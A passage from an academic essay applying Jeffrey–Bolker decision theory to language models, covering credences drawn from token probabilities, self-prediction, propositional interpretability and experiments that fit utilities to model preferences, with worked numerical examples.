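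Broome responds by using the theory for valuation but not for decisions. You would have good reason to be pleased if you learned that you were going to be nice, since your twin would probably be nice too. In a natural sense, it would be better if you were nice. Jeffrey's theory can express this sense, but causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects, can't.

Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, agrees that Jeffrey's rule of choice fails but keeps his account of desire. Both sides evaluate an act on the supposition that the agent performs it, but they differ about what supposing involves. Jeffrey's agent treats the act as evidence and asks how likely the twin is to be nice, given that the agent is nice. A causal agent asks what would happen if it were nice, and leaves its credences about anything it can't influence unchanged. If it started with a credence of 0.5 that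 the twin will be nice, being nice is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and being nasty is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. Jeffrey's calculation uses the same averaging formula with different credences. For Joyce, "all value is news value" from some perspective. He supports this with a theorem that generalises Bolker's to preferences under a supposition and can serve as a foundation for either rule.

Bradley's conditionals suggest a way to put causal beliefs into the algebra itself, but the ones in Bradley's uniqueness theorem are indicative, as in "if I am nice, my twin is nice". The agent will think this probable simply because the twins are alike, so the conditional doesn't separate evidence from influence. The subjunctive "if I were nice, my twin would be nice" does separate them, because it is true only if the twin is going to be nice anyway or the agent can affect the twin's choice. An algebra that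 included subjunctive conditionals could represent what the agent thinks its acts would bring about, but it would still need a rule for using them.

Two agents with the same credences and desirabilities can therefore choose differently in the twins' dilemma, so anyone who infers desirabilities from choices has to assume a rule of choice first. In the clinic example, the two rules select the same reply as long as that reply gives the model no new evidence about the clinics. They could select different replies if many copies of one model were answering similar requests, because each copy's reply would then be evidence of what the others do.

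## Treating what a language model writes and predicts as propositions

A language model seems to supply some of the credences that Jeffrey–Bolker theory needs, since its next-token probabilities determine how likely it is to write any given text. But these are probabilities of propositions about a text, such as "the response begins with 'The dose'", not about vans or clinics.

### Propositions about the text

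*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) works out the probability theory. The proposition that a response begins with certain tokens corresponds to the set of all responses that begin that way. Its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities for those tokens. If a model writes "The" with probability 0.5 and then "dose" with probability 0.2, the response begins with "The dose" with probability 0.1. Joining such propositions with "not", "and" and "or" gives an algebra that also contains propositions like "the response mentions the north clinic".

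The algebra also contains a proposition for each finished response. If a response begins with "The dose" with probability 0.1, and the model then stops with probability 0.3, the proposition that the response is exactly "The dose" has probability 0.03. This proposition specifies the whole text, so no proposition about the text can divide it further. It is an atom, and Bolker's theorem requires an algebra without atoms.

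A model that never stopped would not have this problem. Du and colleagues consider an endless coin toss, which writes "H" or "T" with equal probability forever. Each endless sequence has a probability of zero, and every beginning divides further according to the next letter. But they prove that a transformer always stops eventually:

1. However long the text gets, the internal activity from which a transformer of fixed depth computes its logits stays within fixed bounds.
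2. The logits are therefore bounded too, so softmax gives the end marker at least some fixed probability c above zero at every step.
3. The chance that the model is still writing after n tokens is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero.

If a model is certain to stop, its finished responses have a total probability of 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that the two conditions are equivalent. Every proposition about the text with a probability above zero therefore contains at least one atom, which is a single finished response. In practice developers also set a maximum length, which makes the algebra finite.

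Because Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to these propositions, a ranking of them may satisfy his other conditions and still not come from any credences and desirabilities. We can still use the averaging rule if we start with credences and desirabilities instead of a ranking. For example, the model that writes only "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb", with rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1, follows "a" with another "a" with a probability of 0.881. So "the response begins with 'a'" has a desirability of 0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × 0 = 1.76, and "the response begins with 'b'" has a desirability of 1. The soft values of these beginnings were 2.13 and 1.69, which are higher by 0.37 and 0.69 because a soft value includes the entropy of what comes next and Jeffrey's desirability doesn't.

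### Propositions about the world

Adding propositions about the world removes the atoms. The proposition "The response is exactly 'Send the dose north'" now splits by whether the van is late, and each part splits again by how some coin would land.

However, the next-token distribution gives only the probability of the text, not the probability that the model writes it and the van is late. The text's probability cancels out of Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of writing it, so we don't need that probability to compare the model's options. The model's credences about vans and clinics have to come from another source, such as its answers to questions or its internal activity.

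### Forecasts and decisions

During pretraining, a language model's next-token probabilities are a forecast of what somebody else wrote. When the model responds to a user, a program draws each token according to these probabilities, so they also determine how the model acts.

If a model's next-token probabilities are read as forecasts of its own output, they can't be inaccurate when the program samples at a temperature of 1. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7, "A" will appear about 70% of the time, and a probability of 0.2 would have been just as accurate. Because this calibration is automatic, it isn't a reason to treat the probability as a credence, as good calibration usually is. Temperature raises a similar doubt, since it would be odd to conclude that lowering it changes the model's opinion about what comes next.

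*Prediction and Decision* (2026) contrasts two ways people form a view of their own future. A prediction rests on evidence about what is likely, while a decision rests on reasons for acting. A base model that continues somebody's essay has only something like a prediction. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that post-training moves models towards decision.

Their main evidence is entropy. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own chat responses, its next-token distributions had a median entropy of 0.02, about the same as when one token has 99.7% of the probability. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74, about the same as for an even choice between five or six tokens. Chat responses may be easier to predict whoever wrote them, so Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each model had the lowest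 entropy on its own text, but the base version of Llama showed no such gap.

Post-trained models also narrowed down the topic of an open-ended response before writing its first token. When the researchers started the response on a different topic, the model's entropy rose. This looks more like a decision about the topic than a forecast of it. A more modest explanation is that developers train mainly on the assistant's responses, which makes the network confident on such text. This fits the finding that the effect appeared after training on fixed examples, in which the model never had to continue from its own words.

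One can also ask a model for a forecast that could turn out wrong. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a task in which the model must name the first, second or third word it would write in answer to a question, without answering the question. The model then has both a forecast of the word and a probability of writing that word when it does answer, and the two can disagree.

### Whether agents can have credences about their own acts

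Jeffrey's theory gives agents credences about their own acts. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction", deny that an agent can have such credences while still choosing.

Spohn's argument assumes that an agent's bets reveal its credences. Suppose act A is worth 4 to an agent and act B is worth 5. Someone offers a bet that costs 8 and pays 10 if the agent does A. The net gain of 2 makes A worth 6, so the agent takes the bet and does A, as if its credence in A were at least 0.8. The agent would refuse a bet on A that costs 0.5 and pays 1, because A would still be worth only 4.5, and it would then seem to have a credence of at most 0.5. Both responses depend on the size of the net gain, not on the odds. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, and Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*,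 reply that such bets measure credence poorly, because offering one changes how likely the act is.

Levi, who defends his position in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, has an argument that doesn't need bets. An agent that knows it will choose the best option, and has worked out which one that is, must be certain that it will take that option, so it gives every other option a credence of zero. If options with zero credence are not open to it, only the best option is open, and the rule "choose the best" excludes nothing. Joyce and Hájek reply that an agent can be certain that it won't do something and still be able to do it.

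Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, compare deliberation to a satnav that is recalculating a route. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she then found new evidence and is now pacing the garden. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, though the figure may still be stored in her memory. Whether we call the stored figure a credence is partly a matter of terminology, and Liu and Price think much of the dispute is too.

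This problem arises in practice with reasoning models. Suppose a model would answer "A" with probability 0.6 if it had to reply at once, and with probability 0.99 after reasoning. An experimenter can always interrupt the reasoning and read off a probability, but that probability may describe what the model would do if interrupted and be a poor guide to what it will do if allowed to finish.

### Control as probability that tracks desirability

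Jeffrey's algebra doesn't mark which propositions are under the agent's control. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) fills this gap using only credences and desirabilities. On this account, an agent takes itself to control a set of exclusive options if learning that one of them is best makes that one more probable.

Suppose the model would normally send the vaccine dose north, but might learn that the north clinic's fridge is broken, which would make south the better choice. If E is a fact and L(E) is the event that the agent learns it, Herrmann's conditions for control over a set of options are as follows:

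- For each option, there is some E that the agent might learn and that would make this option the most desirable. For the default option, E can be empty, meaning that the agent learns nothing new.
- Under complete control, the option's probability given L(E) is 1.
- Under partial control, it is higher given L(E) than given E alone, and no other option becomes more probable.
- The agent can never learn that an option is best without this change in its probability.

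Suppose the model replies "south" 90% of the time when it knows the fridge is broken and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and that it finds out in half of the cases where the fridge is broken. The probability of "south" is then 0.5 given that the fridge is broken, and 0.9 given that the model knows it is. By contrast, learning about a drought makes rain more desirable but no more likely.

A model that samples its tokens can satisfy the condition for partial control but not the one for complete control, because softmax gives every reply some probability. The condition for complete control also fits Levi's point about the end of deliberation, because an agent with complete control and nothing left to learn is certain what it will do. Herrmann accepts that there is then no moment at which the agent could have done otherwise.

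Herrmann leaves open whether tracking is enough for control, and there is reason to doubt it. A doctor might read the same test results as a patient and always pick the treatment that is best for the patient. The treatment's probability would then track its desirability for the patient, but the doctor, not the patient, would control which treatment is given. With language models, the tracking condition can also become circular. If we define a reply's desirability as its log probability, probability tracks desirability whatever the model does. The condition is informative only if we measure desirability in some other way, such as by asking the model which result would be better.

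### Sentences and propositions

Suppose a user asks whether the north clinic is open, and the model replies "yes" with probability 0.3, "yeah" with probability 0.25 and "no" with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding outputs "no" because it is the most likely string. But "yes" and "yeah" express the same proposition here, and their combined probability is 0.55, so the most likely answer is that the clinic is open.

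Semantic entropy measures uncertainty in a way that takes this into account. To estimate it, one samples many responses to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same and calculates the entropy of the groups. A common test is whether each response implies the other in the context of the question. In this example, the entropy of the three strings is 1.07 and the entropy of the two answers is 0.69. The difference of 0.38 is uncertainty about wording alone. An even choice between two answers has an entropy of 0.693, so the model is close to undecided. Asvin G. and Lindsey use a coarser version, which groups responses by topic.

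Log probability also conflicts with Jeffrey's desirability when strings are grouped by meaning. The log probabilities of "yes", "yeah" and "no" are −1.20, −1.39 and −0.80. If these are desirabilities, the averaging rule gives "yes or yeah" a value of −1.29, which is worse than "no". If we add the probabilities first and then take the logarithm, "yes or yeah" gets −0.60, which is better than "no". So someone who uses log probability as a utility function has to decide whether it applies to strings or to meanings before they can tell which answer the model prefers.

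The context matters because "yes" expresses the opposite proposition if the user asked whether the clinic is closed. Even after grouping, 0.55 is the probability that the model will say the clinic is open, which may be quite different from its credence that the clinic is open. A model that is 55% confident the clinic is open and always gives the more likely answer would say "yes" every time, and one playing a liar in a story would say "no". Some replies, such as "Send the dose north", are neither true nor false. For these, the relevant propositions are that the model gives the instruction and that the dose goes north.

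### Sensitivity to wording

Suppose a model prefers plan X to plan Y when the prompt describes X as saving 90 of 100 doses, but prefers Y to X when the prompt describes X as wasting 10 of 100 doses. The two descriptions are true in exactly the same possible worlds. If propositions are sets of worlds, the descriptions express the same proposition, which the model has ranked both above and below Y, so no utility function on propositions fits these preferences.

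The alternative is to divide propositions more finely. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a standard view on which propositions are built from concepts. On this view, "saves" and "wastes" express different concepts, so the model has ranked two different propositions and its rankings don't contradict each other. But Jeffrey's theory needs an algebra in which logically equivalent propositions are the same, so its averaging rule can't be applied to these finer propositions without further work.

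The finer division also makes the theory easier to satisfy. If three plans have two wordings each, and we ask about every pair of different plans in all four combinations of wordings, there are 12 questions and 4,096 possible patterns of strict choices.

| What has utility | Patterns that some utility function fits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 6 | 0.15% |
| The plan in a given wording | 426 | 10.4% |
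| The plan in a given wording, next to a given alternative | 4,096 | 100% |

Letting utility depend on wording therefore permits 71 times as many patterns, but the attribution can still fail as long as the same worded plan appears in several questions. The attribution can also be informative if the explanation appeals to a concept. A model that dislikes waste should react the same way to "spoils 10 of 100 doses", to a French translation, and to waste in choices unrelated to vaccines. If only the exact English word "wastes" has the effect, the utility function ranges over texts.

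### What would justify attributing beliefs and desires

So far, the credences and desirabilities have been numbers that an observer assigns. Whether a model really has attitudes to propositions is a further question, and Chalmers calls the project of answering it "propositional interpretability". He argues that this takes more than finding which concepts are active inside a network, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". Researchers must also identify the attitude as well as the proposition. A network that represents "the north clinic has the dose" might believe it, want it to be true, or only be supposing it, and these attitudes lead to very different behaviour.

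Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. He allows for generalised attitudes that need no mind, such as a thermostat's goal that the room be at 70 degrees. He traces the project back to Donald Davidson and David Lewis in the 1970s. Davidson wanted to infer a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while Lewis wanted to infer them from all the physical facts, including those inside the head.

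Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, are closer to Davidson. They first defend the view that language models resemble photocopiers, which pass on meaning without having beliefs or desires. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the texts a model learned from, because the model reliably carries over both the words and the features that make sentences intelligible. Invented names are harder to explain this way. If a model makes up a name for a new delivery route and keeps using it, no earlier text used that name for that route. The name's reference would be easy to explain if the model intended to refer to the route. Lederman and Mahowald don't argue that interpretationism is true, but they conclude that if it is, such behaviour is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

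Goldstein and Levinstein rely more on internal representations. They argue that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for people, but that we can inspect everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that inspection alone can't identify an attitude.

The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to tell from a network's activity whether the sentence the network has just processed is true. An early probe failed when sentences contained "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later probes do better, but Friedman and Duede point out that a probe can succeed by detecting something that usually goes along with truth, such as whether experts widely believe the sentence.

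Their main objection is that a probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't tell whether a system believes a proposition or only accepts it. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A dispatcher may accept that the van will run, to get on with planning, without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Telling them apart therefore requires changing the evidence and the stakes separately and observing what the system does.

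The distinction also matters for Jeffrey's theory because of the impartiality condition. If a model's states are acceptances, which vary with the stakes, they may not supply a single set of credences.

Friedman and Duede make a good case that internal evidence needs to be backed by behaviour, but it doesn't follow that behaviour is enough by itself. The best experiments combine the two. Gilg and colleagues, for example, altered a direction in a network's activity and found that its choices changed, which is evidence that the network uses the representation. Friedman and Duede list such use among the conditions for belief, along with accuracy, coherence and occurrence across many subjects.

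### Whether measured credences could settle Bolker's ambiguity

In principle, one independently measured credence is enough to find the number c that a ranking of propositions does not determine. Whether this works for language models depends on how good the measurements are.

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probability judgements were often incoherent, in ways that resembled human errors. The best current models do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability. In one type of test, a model reads reports on a claim, along with each source's past record. It then gives the probability that the claim is true, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of the claim if that source is careful and if it is careless. The model gives each probability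 in a separate call, so it can't see its other answers. If it gives 0.6 that the source is careful, 0.9 for the claim if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless, its direct answer for the claim should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and this sum in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. He asked some questions in three wordings, which let him separate random variation from incoherence that persists across wordings. The three measures use different averages, so their values can be compared only within a column.

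| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The first two models have average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from variation with wording. Averaging over several wordings would reduce that variation but leave Gemini's persistent incoherence. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence.

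Sets of measured credences are hardly ever exactly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements it measured satisfied its coherence conditions exactly, although small adjustments were usually enough to restore coherence. Even rounding an answer can make it fail an exact test.

How one measures a credence can matter more than these errors. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to one. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the error was 0.293 when the probabilities came from the first token of the reply and 0.122 when the model stated them in words.

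This affects c in the world with a good cell and a bad cell, where the credence in the good cell is 0.5(1 + c). Suppose a model gives the good cell 0.60 when asked about it directly. When asked about the bad cell, it should answer 0.40, but suppose its answer is too high by the size of one of the errors from *Beyond Calibration*.

| Basis for the credence | Credence in the good cell | c | Desirability of the good cell | Desirability of the bad cell |
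|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the good cell | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.83 | −1.25 |
| Question about the bad cell, stated in words | 0.48 | −0.04 | 1.05 | −0.96 |
| Question about the bad cell, from the first token | 0.31 | −0.39 | 1.63 | −0.72 |

We can't tell from the first-token probabilities whether the model gives the good cell the higher probability, which is what we wanted to find out. If the error were 1.5 percentage points, as in Potash's most coherent model, c would lie between 0.17 and 0.23 and the desirability of the bad cell between about −1.2 and −1.3, which would remove most of the ambiguity.

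The measured credences must also be the ones the model's preferences depend on, but a model could output coherent probabilities that play no part in its choices. The theory allows a partial check. "Half of the good cell or half of the bad cell" is exactly as good as a proposition certain to be true, so its credence has to be 0.5 whatever c is. If a model has these preferences but outputs a probability of 0.7 for that proposition, no value of c makes the two consistent.

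## What preference experiments on language models measure

Comparing a model's credences with its preferences requires measuring the preferences too. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of 23 models, and several later experiments respond to their results.

### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

The experiment went as follows.

1. Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's".
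2. They showed a model two of them, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B".
3. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. They also swapped the two options and averaged over both orders, which gave a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.
4. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers started with a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then asked mainly about pairs whose utilities were close and outcomes they had rarely compared.
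5. They checked the fitted utilities against the model's preferences in comparisons outside the fit.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome is a random draw from a normal distribution. If outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below t. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.25. The model should then take x over y 76% of the time, y over z 76% of the time, and x over z 92% of the time. Other variances would change the last figure, but if the first two are 76%, no choice of means and variances can bring the third below 76%. A model that took x over z only 60% of the time would therefore contradict the whole approach, and not just one set of utilities.

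Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Each outcome appears in many comparisons, which left plenty of room for inconsistency. But ranking the descriptions alphabetically would also avoid cycles, so the low rate doesn't show that the models were comparing the outcomes described.

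Some answers still depended on the order of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. As evidence, they found that the utilities fit much better when they averaged over both orders, which turns such cases into ties. However, a model that slightly preferred the car but leaned more strongly towards "A" would give the same answers. The same ambiguity affects Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments.

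### Lotteries, means to ends and open questions

Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with the expected utility of their prizes. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. The smaller gap might partly reflect skill at arithmetic, since some models in Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments seemed to calculate with whatever numbers the prompt contained.

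Other lotteries had no stated probabilities. The utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the expected utility of the individual candidates' victories, as Jeffrey's averaging rule requires for a proposition that can come true in several ways. The discrepancy tended to be smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.68). The test is demanding only if the probabilities come from an independent source, because any value between the utilities of the best and worst candidates' victories is an average under some probabilities.

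The researchers also tested for instrumental value, the value something has as a means to something else. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion with probability 0.7 and slacking off leads to one with probability 0.2. If only the ending matters, the utility gap between the two starting points should be half the gap between the two endings. Larger models' utilities fit this pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely.

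Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence than low cycle rates that attributing a utility function to a model is informative, because the model wasn't given two options to choose from. But the model is still answering a question about what it would prefer, and its answer doesn't affect any painting.

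The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same choices as a simulated assembly of citizens. On new pairs of outcomes, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, the share of its answers that were the highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Training on choices between pairs therefore did not make the utilities better at predicting its answers to open questions.

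Probes of the networks' internal activity could also predict the fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains why such a result is ambiguous. If a model prefers mathematics problems, a probe can predict its preferences by detecting mathematics. A probe that detects value should still predict the model's preferences when a new context changes them.

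### Which domain the question selects

Mazeika and colleagues describe the two options in their prompt as "observations about the state of the world" and ask which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. Although the question is worded as one about world states, "You receive a kayak" leaves almost everything about the world open, including whether there is water nearby and what receiving a kayak would mean for a language model. A model that compares two such descriptions has to fill in the rest or ignore it.

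The evidence suggests that the utilities do not belong to the wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed them after long passages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions. A strong correlation can hide changes in particular outcomes, because outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a gift of $500,000 are likely to stay far apart under any rewording. Still, the same few hundred numbers predicted choices between sentences in different scripts, which there would be no reason to expect if the utility function ranged over exact strings.

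The descriptions therefore behave most like propositions. Each can come true in many ways, keeps about the same utility when translated, and, at least in the election example, has roughly the average utility of the ways it could come true. But a proposition's desirability depends on credences as well as values, so the fitted utilities reflect both.

### How beliefs can look like values

Suppose a model values the lives of two groups equally, and each option is a report that some members of a group have been rescued. The model assigns a credence of 0.9 to reports about the first group and 0.6 to reports about the second, and a false report is worth nothing to it. A report of 10 rescues in the first group is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 lives to the model, and so is a report of 15 rescues in the second. Anyone who took the reports at face value would conclude that the model values the first group's lives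 1.5 times as much as the second's.

The distortion can be far larger if value rises more slowly than the number of lives saved. If saving N lives has value ln(1 + N) in both groups, a report of 99 rescues in the first group is exactly as good as a report of 999 in the second, because 0.9 × ln 100 = 0.6 × ln 1,000. The model seems to value the first group's lives about ten times as much, although the only difference is the probability it assigns to each group's reports being true (0.9 and 0.6).

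This matters for the paper's most quotable results, its exchange rates. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then calculated how many lives in one country equal one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b, divided by a, so a modest gap in utility can become a large ratio of lives. The fitted numbers can't distinguish a low value for American lives from doubts about the reports.

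Even if the model takes each option as a fact, so that its credence in the report drops out, its other beliefs can still affect the exchange rate. If it expects a rescued person to live another 45 years in one country and 30 in another, and values each year equally, the exchange rate is again 1.5. An experimenter could ask the model for these expectations separately, or state in both options that doctors have confirmed the rescue and that each patient will live 30 more years. If the exchange rate then moved to 1, the original difference came from the model's beliefs. This is the same strategy as changing only the believed consequences of a reply.

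### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether such utilities motivate a model to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman studied seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome: rescues of people by religion, rescues of people by country, rescues of animals, and political policies. They held back 5% of the outcome pairs from each fit. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices, and no fit scored below 88.9%.

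Each model then wrote two versions of the same piece for a competition. The pieces were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking for one version and from the bottom third for the other. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, compared the two versions.

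Zhou and Ackerman ran several more comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would detect the difference. The table leaves out ties.

| Version A | Version B | Share of wins for A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
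| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Across 28 combinations of seven models and four kinds of writing, telling a model to try hard clearly improved the work in 25, while offering it a preferred outcome did so in none. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% when a highly ranked outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a low-ranked one was, and 57.3% when nothing was.

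### What the null result leaves open

More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between highly ranked and low-ranked outcomes ended in ties, so the 51.2% describes only the 3,865 in which the judges chose a winner. This makes it even harder to argue that a large effect went unnoticed. However, judged quality is not quite the same as effort. Instructions to try hard made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports.

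A model might also want an outcome without expecting its work to bring that outcome about. Let c be its credence that the sponsor is real, and Δp the amount by which extra effort would raise its chance of winning. Extra effort is then worthwhile if

c × Δp × (utility of the outcome − utility of no outcome)

exceeds the cost of the effort. Suppose a highly ranked outcome is worth 10 more than nothing and a low-ranked one 1 more, effort costs 0.5, and Δp is 0.2. A model that fully believes the offer gains 2 from trying hard for the better outcome and only 0.2 for the worse one, so it should try harder for the better one. If its credence in the sponsor is 0.1, the better outcome also yields only 0.2, and it should make no extra effort for either.

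The successful comparisons don't rule out this explanation, because an instruction to try hard works whether or not the sponsor exists. The harmful outcomes are more informative because they lowered the quality of the work, which would be unexpected if the model didn't believe in the sponsor at all. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, so a model might write worse whenever its prompt mentions a harmful project, even one it considers fictional.

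Zhou and Ackerman found that even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work from the models than a competition with no stated prize. The models did better when told to try hard, so they weren't already doing their best work for the low-ranked outcomes.

The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that utilities fitted to described outcomes also act as incentives for these models to work well. The utilities still summarize the models' choices, since they predicted new choices of the same kind very accurately. The result also does not settle whether consequences can influence which answer a model gives. The models that Betley and colleagues tested moved their estimates towards the good cause, but this only required giving a different number, not doing better work. Those experiments also included more capable models, while Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest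 frontier models because of the cost.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether models' preferences influence their behaviour when they are not told to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, preferences between entities predicted which donations the models recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a donation is close to answering a question about preferences, so predicting it is only weak evidence that the fitted utilities apply beyond such answers. Refusals are less like those answers, so predicting them is somewhat stronger evidence.

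### Letting models decline to choose

All these fits rely on forced choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when models may also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, using pairs from a list of 16 that included privacy, truthfulness and justice, and called the answers stated preferences. They then inferred revealed preferences from the same models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

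When models could decline to choose between the abstract values but not in the dilemmas, agreement between the two sets of choices rose. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The option to decline filtered out weak preferences that a forced choice would have recorded as real. But when models could also decline in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below.

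That fall is partly due to small samples, because Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers. If a model answers neutrally in 99% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only about 30 decisions remain from which to rank 16 values, so a low correlation is weak evidence about its preferences. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers about the abstract values were neutral, which suggests that preferences in other studies are complete largely because the models were told to pick one option.

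"Depends" is also a natural answer if the options are propositions. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on whose secret it is and who is asking. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent averages over such cases using its credences, and a model that outputs "Depends" has not taken that average.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably improve agreement between the ranking and the model's choices. It often reduced agreement, and it consistently did so for Claude models. If the stated ranking described what already guided the choices, reminding the model of it should not have reduced agreement.

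### Measuring beliefs separately

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) addressed the mixing of beliefs and values in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one conversation for the probability that the patient had a certain condition, and in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision.

If p is the probability of illness, diagnosing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected loss of p times the loss from a missed illness. Deferring has a fixed loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferral. The model should rule out the illness when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. The researchers could use the model's decisions and stated probabilities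 to estimate the relative weights it gives these losses.

This setting is close to Savage's theory. Whether the patient is ill is a state the model can't control, and the penalties are assigned to consequences such as a missed illness. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were optimal given the model's stated probabilities and three sets of penalties.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
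|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models were poor at reporting the costs that their decisions implied. The fitted costs accounted for those decisions much better, partly because the models deferred almost every time in some settings. A deferral cost near zero fits that behavior but reveals little about how a model compares false alarms with missed illnesses.

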